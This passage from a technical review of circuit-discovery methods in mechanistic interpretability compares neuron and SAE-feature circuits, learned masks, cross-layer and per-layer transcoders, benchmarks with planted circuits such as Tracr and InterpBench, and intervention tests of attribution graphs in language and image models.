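The task is also narrow. The sentences follow templates, each token position has a fixed role, and there are only two possible answers. The four types aren't independent tests, because *Sparse Feature Circuits* found that Pythia and Gemma handle the two "across" types with largely the same features. Neurons might do worse on questions that need many specific facts, where a neuron that responds to several unrelated things would be more of a problem.

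### Whether features are easier to label

Even if neurons and features give equally small circuits, a researcher still has to understand what each unit does. In the Pythia experiments, crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from the circuits as more interpretable than randomly chosen features.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* also tested whether people could act on the labels. The team trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse female, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The team found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions, read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female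 professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

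Accuracy on gender should be close to 50%, meaning the classifier no longer reveals gender. The team planned to repeat the procedure with neurons but gave up because essentially none were interpretable. Choosing neurons using the balanced data, which the human judges never saw, still gave worse results than having people judge features.

This is the best evidence for the features, because a person used the labels to fix a real problem. But "neurons" was again used loosely to mean coordinates of activation vectors, and nobody in that experiment tried to label the MLP activations that performed so well in Llama.

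*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examines the labels of MLP activations in a 500-node circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase. The important neurons at the subject and the preposition after it are mostly in the middle layers and encode the noun's number. Those at the last noun before the verb are in late layers and encode the verb's number. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and neuron 10537 in layer 29 fires before forms of "be".

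The automatically generated labels are much less helpful. Neuron 4140 is labeled as responding to words for "qualities or categories" when its activation is positive and to a plural suffix when it is negative. The label for neuron 12056 in layer 19 includes the Portuguese word "podem", but the team found that the neuron's negative activations mark plural subjects in English. A neuron needs two labels because both its positive and negative activations can be informative, whereas an SAE feature needs only one because its activation is never negative.

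So people can interpret at least some of these neurons, but it takes more work than the labels suggest. The paper names the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as its main limitation, and calls for better ways to group and describe them. Features don't fully solve this problem either, since the interpreted circuit in Pythia had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In a fair test, people would label neurons and features from equally faithful circuits without knowing which were which.

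### Masks over SAE features in Gemma 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, keeps the SAE features but changes the method for selecting them. It also points out that an SAE that reconstructs its input badly leaves more information in the error node, so a circuit needs fewer other nodes to reach a given faithfulness. At the extreme, an SAE that reconstructs nothing gives a perfectly faithful but uninformative circuit made only of error nodes.

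The Llama experiments allowed SAE circuits to include error nodes that scored highly enough. This may have made the features look sparser than they are, which strengthens the case for neurons there. But error nodes are hard to leave out. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* found that ablating the residual-stream error nodes in a Gemma-2-2B circuit for agreement across a relative clause completely destroyed the model's performance.

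The Gemma 9B project avoids error nodes by using only four SAEs, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart, so that fewer errors accumulate. Later layers receive everything through the residual stream, so they can use only the features kept at each of these points. The team trained a mask to keep a small set of features that still matched the full model's logit difference, and compared this method with integrated gradients.

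The masks gave more faithful circuits with fewer features on every task:

- On agreement across a relative clause, the two methods were fairly close.
- On a task about looking up a key in a Python dictionary, integrated gradients never recovered half of the performance.
- On the John and Mary task, both needed many features, because each name must have a feature at all four points to reach the output.

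One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. Masks trained with different size penalties were almost nested, so the method seems to find a stable core.

The dictionary circuit was small enough to reveal a flaw in the model. The model decides whether a key exists using features that detect a repeated token, but these features fire on any repetition. The team tested this with a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value but not a key, and asked for the entry under "Ethan". Python would report an error, but Gemma gave only 8% probability to the error message and 66% to "1", the start of a number.

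In the report's comments, one reader asked why the masks had done so well when Subnetwork Probing, which uses nearly the same technique, had only roughly matched ACDC in earlier comparisons. The reader suggested that either those comparisons were unfair, because Subnetwork Probing removed nodes while ACDC removed edges, or something about SAE features favours masks. The team replied that earlier work had measured overlap with hand-built circuits instead of faithfulness, and that SAE features probably explained most of the difference, though the team had not tested neurons.

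The report proposes that masks choose features that work together, while integrated gradients can keep a feature but drop others that its effect depends on. This is plausible but untested on the real circuits. A simpler explanation is that masks are trained on almost the same quantity that the faithfulness score measures. Consistent with this, masks had no advantage on completeness, where integrated gradients sometimes scored slightly better. Matryoshka masks later had the highest CPR on neurons as well as on SAE features, so masks don't seem to need SAE features to do well.

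Another commenter compared the method to lasso, a form of regression that tends to keep one variable from a strongly interacting group. A sparse mask has the same weakness, as the OR gate showed. The circuits also contain only nodes, without measured connections between them. The arrows in the team's diagrams show only the direction in which attention can move information, and a feature that appears at layer 20 may come from any earlier layer.

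### An attempt to explain ordinary text in GPT-2

Most successes so far are on templates, and most of the circuits that people checked were sets of nodes. In a LessWrong post, David describes a project that tried to explain individual predictions on ordinary text by following the edges between SAE features. The team reimplemented the algorithm from *Sparse Feature Circuits* in GPT-2 Small and applied it to five prompts, starting each time with the feature that had the largest estimated effect on the prediction.

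| Prompt | Model's top token | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various people called Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | "Code" |

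The team judged that only the features for the parenthesis and for "question" matched the model's top token. Even for these two, the edges leading into the feature were uninformative. In both cases, the three strongest edges came from two features with no clear meaning and one that responds to casual exclamations, and at least two of these three features were the same for both prompts.

David concludes that SAE features describe each layer too locally for researchers to combine them into a full explanation, and that Anthropic's graphs probably work because of the cross-layer design of its transcoders (CLTs). The evidence for this is weak. The project covered five prompts, and on two of them the model gave its top token a probability below 10%, so those two offered little behaviour to explain. The team didn't test CLTs or neurons on the same prompts.

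The scoring method could also be the problem. The project used a single gradient for each feature, whereas *Sparse Feature Circuits* used ten-step integrated gradients because the plain gradient was inaccurate in early layers. The project also used no contrast pairs. Without them, units that are active on almost any text can score highly, as some neurons did in the Llama study of the Dallas question. This may be why the same unhelpful features appeared on two unrelated prompts. Per-layer transcoders, which don't cross layers, had already given readable paths for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, so the SAE circuits' problems may not come from lacking a cross-layer design.

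## Tests on models whose true circuit is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model. When researchers report that a method found the right circuit in GPT-2, they mean that it agreed with a circuit people had identified by hand or with the result of a slower method, and either of those can be wrong.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction to the gradient estimate and treats exact patching as the truth. On the John and Mary task, exact patching ranks head 4.11 of GPT-2 Small 7th, the plain gradient estimate ranks it 27th, and the corrected estimate ranks it 12th. But the ranking from exact patching changes with the corrupted prompt and the patching direction, so matching it doesn't prove that a method found the heads the model uses.

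Hand-built circuits have similar problems. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) patched single nodes of GPT-2 Small on 10,000 John and Mary prompts and counted how often the answer changed. Some nodes outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first MLP layer, which isn't in the published circuit, changed the answer on 99.9% of the prompts.

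The alternative is to choose a circuit in advance and build a model around it.

### Circuits compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for building transformers whose circuits are known. It turns a short program into a model's weights. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations roughly correspond to attention heads and MLP layers.

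One compiled program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For example, the input a, x, b, x gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. An MLP layer writes 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these values up to and including the current position. The compiler gives each variable its own direction in the residual stream, which has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the x marker and one for the fraction. Anyone can read off the true circuit, which runs from the tokens to the MLP layer, then to the head and the output.

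Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and Subnetwork Probing on this program and on one that reverses a list. They scored each method by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of all true edges that the circuit includes against the share of all false edges that it includes, as the circuit grows. A perfect method scores 1.

| Method and ablation | Fraction of x | Reversing a list |
|---|---|---|
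| ACDC, corrupted inputs | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| ACDC, zeros | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges, corrupted inputs | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges, zeros | 0.829 | 0.801 |

The score of 0.200 looks worse than guessing partly because Conmy and colleagues joined the measured points with pessimistic steps instead of straight lines. For example, a method that only ever returns one circuit, with half of the true edges and a tenth of the false ones, would have an area under the curve of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with steps and 0.70 with straight lines.

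The choice of ablation does affect the results. Zero ablation works well on a compiled model because parts the program doesn't use already output zero, so zeroing them changes nothing. Corrupted inputs probably work badly because some of what the program needs is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. To reverse a list, for example, the model has to work out positions, which don't depend on the tokens in the list.

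Conmy and colleagues also tested networks that should contain no circuit, which they made by scrambling the weights of a small model that performs induction. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, that any circuit a method finds in such a network should be spurious. Subnetwork Probing still found subgraphs that came closer to the target behaviour, mainly with zero ablation, while ACDC did not. This is a risk for learned masks in general, because training can build a subgraph that performs the task from parts that did not perform it together in the full network.

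### Trained models with a planted circuit

Compiled models look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to implement a circuit of their choice. Their InterpBench collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified John and Mary circuit. The training combines three penalties:

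- The network must give the right answer.
- If the experimenter patches a part of the circuit with its value from another input, in both the network and the original program, the two outputs must match.
- If the experimenter patches a part of the network that lies outside the circuit, the output must not change.

The last penalty is the new one, and an example shows why it matters. Suppose the task is to compute 3x + 2 and only one of the network's three nodes is meant to belong to the circuit. That node could write 3x + 2 while the other two write x and −x. The outputs of the two extra nodes always cancel, so the network passes the first two tests. But patching either extra node alone changes the network's output, so a circuit discovery method would be right to include both.

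Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed both patching tests on every validation example, but the known circuits are still not a perfect reference. With corrupted inputs or mean ablation, nodes outside the circuit have almost no effect, but with zero ablation some have a large effect. In the worst case, zeroing the median node outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Zero ablation gave perfect results on the compiled models, but its results here disagree with the known circuits.

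On these models, ACDC recovered the edges best overall, but its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. ACDC beat Subnetwork Probing on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had looked about equally good in earlier comparisons. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because of the strict training. EAP-IG was designed to solve this problem of flat gradients.

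Mueller and colleagues included one planted circuit in MIB. They trained their own six-layer transformer to implement the simplified John and Mary circuit, in which a duplicate-token head feeds an S-inhibition head, which feeds a name mover. Because the true edges are known, they could score discovery methods by AUROC instead of CMD and CPR.

| Method | AUROC over edges |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, one activation at a time | 0.81 |
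| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned constants as ablation values | 0.77 |
| UGS (learned edge mask) | 0.74 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Gradient patching of nodes, integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Gradient patching of nodes | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 |

Most of the differences between the top scores are too small to mean much. Random scores should average 0.5 but averaged 0.44 over three seeds, which gives a sense of the noise on a single small model.

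With EAP, mean ablation did at least as well as corrupted prompts. The known circuit doesn't depend on any ablation, so this result supports the view that mean ablation did worse on GPT-2 Small only because of how MIB tests circuits there. Information flow routes matched EAP-IG here, although they scored worse than random edges on the John and Mary task in Llama. A method can apparently find many of the right edges and still give circuits with poor faithfulness scores.

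Exact patching's score of 0.28 is odd, because it means that true edges tended to rank below false ones. Mueller and colleagues attributed the method's poor score on Qwen to having too few prompts and scoring edges one at a time, which could explain a score near 0.5 but not easily one this low. Plain EAP did well here but badly on Gupta and colleagues' 16 models, so a method's score on one planted circuit is evidently a poor guide to its score on another.

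Gupta and colleagues did not test learned features on InterpBench, because models that perform one small task have too few features for the results to mean much. Scoring attribution graphs against InterpBench's known circuits would also be unfair. Training does not penalize a component that adds the same constant on every prompt, and the component counts as outside the circuit, but an attribution graph would give it an edge.

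### A two-step circuit that a CLT turns into one step

For attribution graphs, the closest thing to an answer key comes from a small research team that spent a week testing CLTs and published the results as an online post. The team set the weights of a tiny model by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. XOR is true when the two inputs differ. The model has two MLP layers and no attention. Four neurons in layer 0 detect the differences:

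$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One neuron in layer 1 combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs determine e to h, and those four values determine i. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the true circuit is known. If only one XOR is true, the sum is 1 and the threshold cancels it. The result is nonzero only when both are true.

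The team then trained a PLT and a CLT, each with 32 features per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the MLP layers' outputs perfectly. In the PLT, the layer-1 features read only e, f, g and h and are active only on the four inputs whose answer is true, so the PLT keeps both steps.

The CLT uses eight layer-0 features as a lookup table and has no active layer-1 features. Four represent the four input combinations that make the answer true, and they write directly to i, one layer later. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and push i back down. An attribution graph built from this CLT would show the inputs producing e through h and, separately, the inputs producing i, with no edge from e to i.

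This matters when someone intervenes. On the first row of the table, setting e to 0 in the real model gives i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so the answer flips. In the CLT's version, i comes directly from the layer-0 features, so setting e to 0 leaves i at 1.

Patching the neurons would avoid this mistake. Suppose the first row is the clean input and the second is the corrupted one. Replacing e with its corrupted value on the edge into i changes the output from 1 to 0, which reveals the second step. The edge from g scores 0 because g is 1 on both inputs, so the researcher would need other input pairs to find the whole circuit. This model is also easy to patch, since every neuron does exactly one thing.

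### Why training favours the shortcut

The cause is the sparsity penalty, which applies to active features and increases very little when a CLT feature already active in layer 0 also writes to later layers. In CLTs that fix the number of active features, additional decoders (the vectors that a feature writes to each layer) add no penalty.

In the version that Anthropic uses, the penalty also grows with the length of the decoders, but it measures them as one long vector. For a feature with decoders $w_1$ to $w_N$, the length is

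$$\sqrt{\lVert w_1 \rVert^2 + \dots + \lVert w_N \rVert^2}$$

If all the decoders have length 1, this is $\sqrt{N}$. A feature that writes to all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small therefore counts as about 3.5, while 12 separate features with one decoder each would count as 12. In the Boolean model, a second decoder raises a feature's length from 1 to 1.41, so the shortcut adds 0.41 to the penalty, while a new layer-1 feature would add 1.

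A shallow shortcut sometimes needs so many features that the saving disappears. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, 1,024 input combinations would make the answer true, and a table with a feature for each would be much larger than the two-step circuit. The team concedes that such shortcuts may be infeasible in real models, where the inputs are far more varied.

Anthropic introduced these cross-layer decoders so that a CLT can represent a feature once when several layers in a row strengthen it. However, a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look the same in the graph as a shortcut past layers 1 to 9. To tell them apart, the team proposes blocking what the early layer passes to the later one in the original model. If the behaviour survives, the layers were probably reinforcing one feature, and if it breaks, the later layer was using the earlier result.

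The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that ordinary per-layer transcoders can also rely on shortcuts or memorisation and then fail on unfamiliar data. It describes a remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalises the transcoder when its derivatives differ from the original layer's. In the Boolean model, this penalty should reveal the CLT's error, because i changes with e in the real layer 1 but not in the CLT's version.

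### Signs of the shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma

The team looked for the same bias in real models, where the evidence can only be indirect. They trained a CLT and a PLT on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLT had similar numbers in every layer, even though the team trained all layers jointly, so the activations don't explain the CLT's imbalance.

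The researchers compared the public CLT from Hanna and colleagues with a public set of PLTs in Gemma-2-2B. They built graphs for a mix of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet, and added up the positive contributions to the top answer layer by layer. The total grew roughly linearly with depth for the PLTs, while nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT. The post gives the sample as 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the figure caption, and nothing else in it settles which is right.

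Neither result proves that the CLTs are wrong. A feature that starts in layer 0 and persists counts entirely towards layer 0 in this measure, so even a good CLT would shift some of the total to the early layers. CLT graphs also don't always lose the middle step. The Dallas graphs, for example, include Texas features.

The team's most concrete example is the MIT licence, a software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features together produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses general grammar and adds a small correction from memory.

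The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that encode single tokens or fire on almost every input. The graph looks like pure memorisation, and the team could not find the present-tense group in it.

Some evidence suggests that the group is real. It fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it on the licence changed "sell" to "selling", and suppressing it on an invented licence had a similar effect. But it missed 9 of the 20 prompts it should have fired on, so it is a less clean detector than the team suggests. The team also acknowledges that Gemma might use a shallow lookup here, in which case the PLT would be showing steps that don't exist.

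### What the commenters disputed

Several readers of the post questioned whether a shallow but accurate account is wrong in any way that matters. One argued that faithfulness is about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested feeding the Boolean model values other than +1 and −1 to see whether the CLT's outputs diverge from the model's. The team liked the idea but thought faithfulness required more than matching outputs, since a model could multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school and get the same answers with different circuits. The commenter replied that an unfaithful circuit concerned them only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

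The Boolean model partly answers this, because the CLT's version wrongly predicts what happens when an experimenter changes e even on one of the 16 training inputs. This error matters for deciding which part to switch off, but not for only predicting outputs.

Another commenter said that one could build a faithful one-layer CLT for this task, since a single MLP layer can compute the whole function, and that the licence example might only show a CLT missing one feature in one case. The team answered that no one-layer account can be faithful to a model that takes two steps, and that the missing feature was their point, because the sparsity penalty rewards such omissions. The theory does predict these omissions, but one example cannot show how common they are. The team said they were working on more cases.

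The team's preferred fix is to penalise the length of each layer's decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers scales with N instead of $\sqrt{N}$. A reader who tried this on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 commented that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. This is a single informal report, but it suggests that decoder lengths are not the whole explanation. The team also proposed limiting each feature to a few downstream layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts but not those that skip a single layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes allocating sparsity across a transcoder's layers dynamically.

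### No shared test yet

Studies have scored patching and learned-mask methods by AUROC on compiled programs and on trained models with planted circuits. Tests of CLTs and PLTs use a Boolean model with five neurons and no attention, and record whether a step is present or missing. The circuits, units and scores differ, so an AUROC of 0.74 for UGS can't be ranked against the result for a CLT that lost a layer. No published study appears to have run both families on the same planted circuit.

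The choice of circuit could also decide which method does better. The OR gate from earlier hides its inputs from one-at-a-time patching, but not from an attribution graph that gives the cancelling neuron its own node. The Boolean model hides part of its circuit from a CLT graph but not from patching. A fair shared test would need both kinds of circuit, some circuits in which a signal acts by moving a head's attention, and models with enough features to make a transcoder worth training. Gupta and colleagues suggest training InterpBench models at a finer scale than whole heads and planting several circuits in each model, which would partly meet these needs.

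## Which findings later interventions confirm

For an ordinary language model, the best check on a claimed circuit is an intervention that could have refuted it. No published study appears to have applied the same later test to a patching-based circuit and an attribution graph for the same model and task, so the evidence allows only an indirect comparison of the two approaches.

How much a test can show depends on how the researcher found the circuit. A patching score is already the result of an intervention. Suppose a researcher scores each edge by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted prompt, keeps the highest-scoring edges, and then measures faithfulness by corrupting all the others on similar prompts. High faithfulness shows that edges with small separate effects also have a small combined effect, which isn't guaranteed. But the test uses the same contrast and ablation as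 the search, so it misses the same components. For example, a name detector that scores zero in the search can also be left out of the circuit without lowering faithfulness.

The edges of an attribution graph are predictions about the original model, and an intervention on the original can refute them. Four kinds of test are more independent of either method:

- **New prompts.** A circuit should still reproduce the behaviour on sentences that played no part in the search.
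- **Another ablation.** A circuit found with corrupted prompts should also hold up under mean ablation, or the researcher should be able to explain why it doesn't.
- **Steering to a predicted new output.** Many kinds of damage would make a model stop answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento". The steering of neuron groups in Llama was a test of this kind.
- **Matched random controls.** The experimenter makes an equally large change to parts that should be irrelevant and checks that the effect disappears.

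### How well graphs predict perturbations in the original model

Steering a CLT feature is awkward because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output is partly a response to layer 2. If an experimenter changes layer 2, lets layer 3 respond, and then adds the feature's own contribution to layer 3, they count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding them at those values. The model's MLPs respond to the change only after that range.

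This procedure nearly guarantees that some tests will succeed. Suppose that in a graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. With attention patterns frozen, A directly affects B through fixed linear weights, the same weights used to calculate the edge's value. If the edge is 2, removing A lowers B's input by about 2, and is certain to do so if the range of held layers ends where B reads its input. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat only the effects on C and the token as a real test. For the same reason, the change in Haiku's answer after the team suppressed the Dallas features is probably better evidence than the weakening of the Texas features.

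The team also ran tests that didn't rely on hand-picked groups. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this effect best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. Activations can be read without a graph, so this result shows that the graph adds information.

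The correlation of 0.72 between influence and the measured effect of one feature on another comes from a similar test, also on 20 prompts. It has two weaknesses:

- It includes direct effects, which the procedure nearly guarantees, alongside knock-on effects, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone could be lower.
- Influence has no sign, so the team compared it with the absolute size of each effect. If the graph shows A exciting B but removing A makes B stronger, the pair can still count in the graph's favour.

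The most demanding test is the one described earlier, in which the team made the same change in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. If the error is normalised by the squared length of the true change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even with the best scaling of the prediction. In that case, nearly all of the error at that layer comes from the direction of the predicted change, and its size is about right.

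Further downstream, the predicted size is also badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model holds its normalisation factors fixed, whereas the original model rescales its activations after a perturbation. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the original activations better. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had roughly the same cosine similarities as CLTs.

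A graph therefore predicts the effects of an intervention more reliably a layer or two later than at the end of a long chain. CLT graphs have shorter chains, which should help. In one example, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. But the paths may be shorter because the CLT skips a step that the model takes, as in the Boolean toy model.

In the case studies, too, interventions confirm the direction of the predicted effects but leave their size uncertain. Setting features to zero often changed Haiku's output too little, so the team had to push them to negative multiples of their value. When they inserted features from another prompt, they often used activations well above the usual range. They suspect that these interventions capture only part of the mechanism and that the rest keeps supporting the original answer.

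Predictions about the exact new answer are even less reliable. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made Haiku answer 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The graph correctly showed which pathway would fail, but not what Haiku would answer instead.

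### Single-feature ablations in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test without freezing attention. Their main model, FLUX.1[schnell], is a transformer that turns random noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. Image and text have separate MLP layers and exchange information through attention. The researchers trained transcoders for these layers and adapted circuit tracing so that each graph explains why one feature is active, instead of why the model produced an output.

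The team designed the test for 86 graphs. From each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, removed one at a time from the original model, and measured how the input to each of the other 29 changed. This gave 870 pairs per graph. On a set of 30 graphs, the rank correlation between influence and measured effect averaged 0.658 when the team built each graph with 500 backward passes, and 0.691 with 1,500.

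These figures are close to the 0.72 from Ameisen and colleagues, although here the attention patterns could respond to each ablation. This suggests that frozen attention does not ruin a graph's predictions about its most influential features, at least in this model. It provides little evidence about tasks like the John and Mary one, where the computation depends on changing where heads attend. The 86 graphs also come from the team's own case studies, and the team acknowledges that these are not an independent sample.

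The same study contains one of the better-controlled tests of whether a graph helps a researcher choose what to change. When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX usually generates a red one. The team suppressed a feature that is active on red regions of an image, along with three other features that they chose using one of four methods. They used 8 prompts with 30 random seeds each, and an annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

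| How the team chose the other three features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
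| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's 5.4-point lead over co-activation is not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage is that its features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images, or about 33 of 240. Thirty of those failures came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where the strawberry was destroyed on all 30 seeds. The other seven prompts account for only about three.

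The graph and co-activation ranked in the same order on two other image models, though a vision-language model judged those images instead of a person. Co-activation takes little compute and performed nearly as well as the graph, so graphs seem to help only modestly with steering. None of the comparisons included a patching method, which could also have ranked the candidate features.

Another case study tested a prediction that would be hard to make without signed edges. In the graph for a cat feature, a text feature that is active on the word "dog" has negative edges to cat features, as if it kept cats out of pictures of dogs. Mazur and colleagues tried three interventions on prompts that asked for a dog:

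- Inverting the suppressing feature alone never produced a cat (0 of 36 images).
- Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced only one cat.
- Doing both, at lower strengths, turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images.

They had expected the suppressing feature to have no effect on its own, because other features represent the dog. However, they changed the strengths as well as the combination, so the result doesn't isolate the suppressor's contribution.

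In the same study, suppressing a feature for reflections in water mostly weakened or removed the reflections. As a control, suppressing two features from the same layer with about 1% as much direct attribution, at the same strength, left all 85 images unchanged.

### Labelled groups against random features

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) contains the largest controlled test of feature labels in a language model, using Gemma-2-2B and a public CLT. The method automates the grouping that researchers usually do by hand. It tests each feature in a graph on four or five related prompts to see which words the feature responds to, then assigns it a role by fixed rules. On the Dallas prompt, it produces groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin".

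To test the groups, they tried to swap one answer for another. For a prompt about Indiana, they suppressed the features that the method had labelled for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota, then checked whether the model named Minnesota's capital. Attention was free to change. They compared the results with two controls:

- Random features, with the same number in each layer, drawn from outside every labelled group.
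- The features with the most influence in the graph, whatever their labels, up to the same total influence.

| Task | Pairs | Swaps that worked, labelled groups | Swaps that worked, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
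| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Changing the high-influence features produced the intended answer on only 4.2% of the state pairs and 4.4% of the book pairs. Influence therefore identifies features that matter, but not which ones to change to get a particular answer. Labels add that information, and automatic labels worked about as well as human ones. In 49 attempts to redirect other states' prompts to Austin, feature groups labelled automatically succeeded 40 times, and groups that people had labelled for the Dallas graph succeeded 38 times.

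These rates are the best result over several attempts. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and, after a miss, searched for a better amplification strength. The random control also got a strength search but only three attempts. With seven independent attempts, its rate on the state task would rise from 0.7% to about 1.6%, so the extra attempts explain almost none of the gap. The success criterion is lenient because a swap counts if the generated text contains the first piece of the target answer.

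The swaps test what the groups represent more than how they connect. One group that the researchers could amplify contains features for the answer, such as those that promote "Austin". Amplifying these can produce "Austin" whether or not the model goes through "Texas". The best combination of groups varied from pair to pair, and using all the groups was often worse than using some. A swap that succeeds with the state group alone is better evidence for the two-step path.

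In three of the four tasks, the random features weakened the original answer more than the labelled ones did, although they almost never produced the intended new answer. A researcher who measured only the drop in the original answer would have ranked the random features above the labelled ones. For both attribution graphs and patching-based circuits, then, a behaviour failing when a part is ablated is weak evidence that the part has the claimed role.

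### Two conditions for calling a feature a plan

Some claims need more than one intervention because they describe more than one effect. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and a "rabbit" feature influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a general definition. An internal representation of a future word counts as a plan only if it meets two conditions:

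- **Forward planning.** It causes the model to output that word later.
- **Backward planning.** It causes the model to write a context that makes the word fit.

Decoding a future word from a model's activations doesn't show that the model is planning, because a model that always outputs the same word would also pass this test. Even forward planning doesn't show that the future word affects the words before it. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and later output it, but it would write "is" in between anyway.

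Hanna and Ameisen used interventions to test per-layer transcoder graphs of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an" because the answer is "accountant". The graph for the 14B model shows features for "accountant" feeding into features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made models less likely to output "an", and multiplying them by five on examples that models had got wrong made "an" more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", the more common choice.

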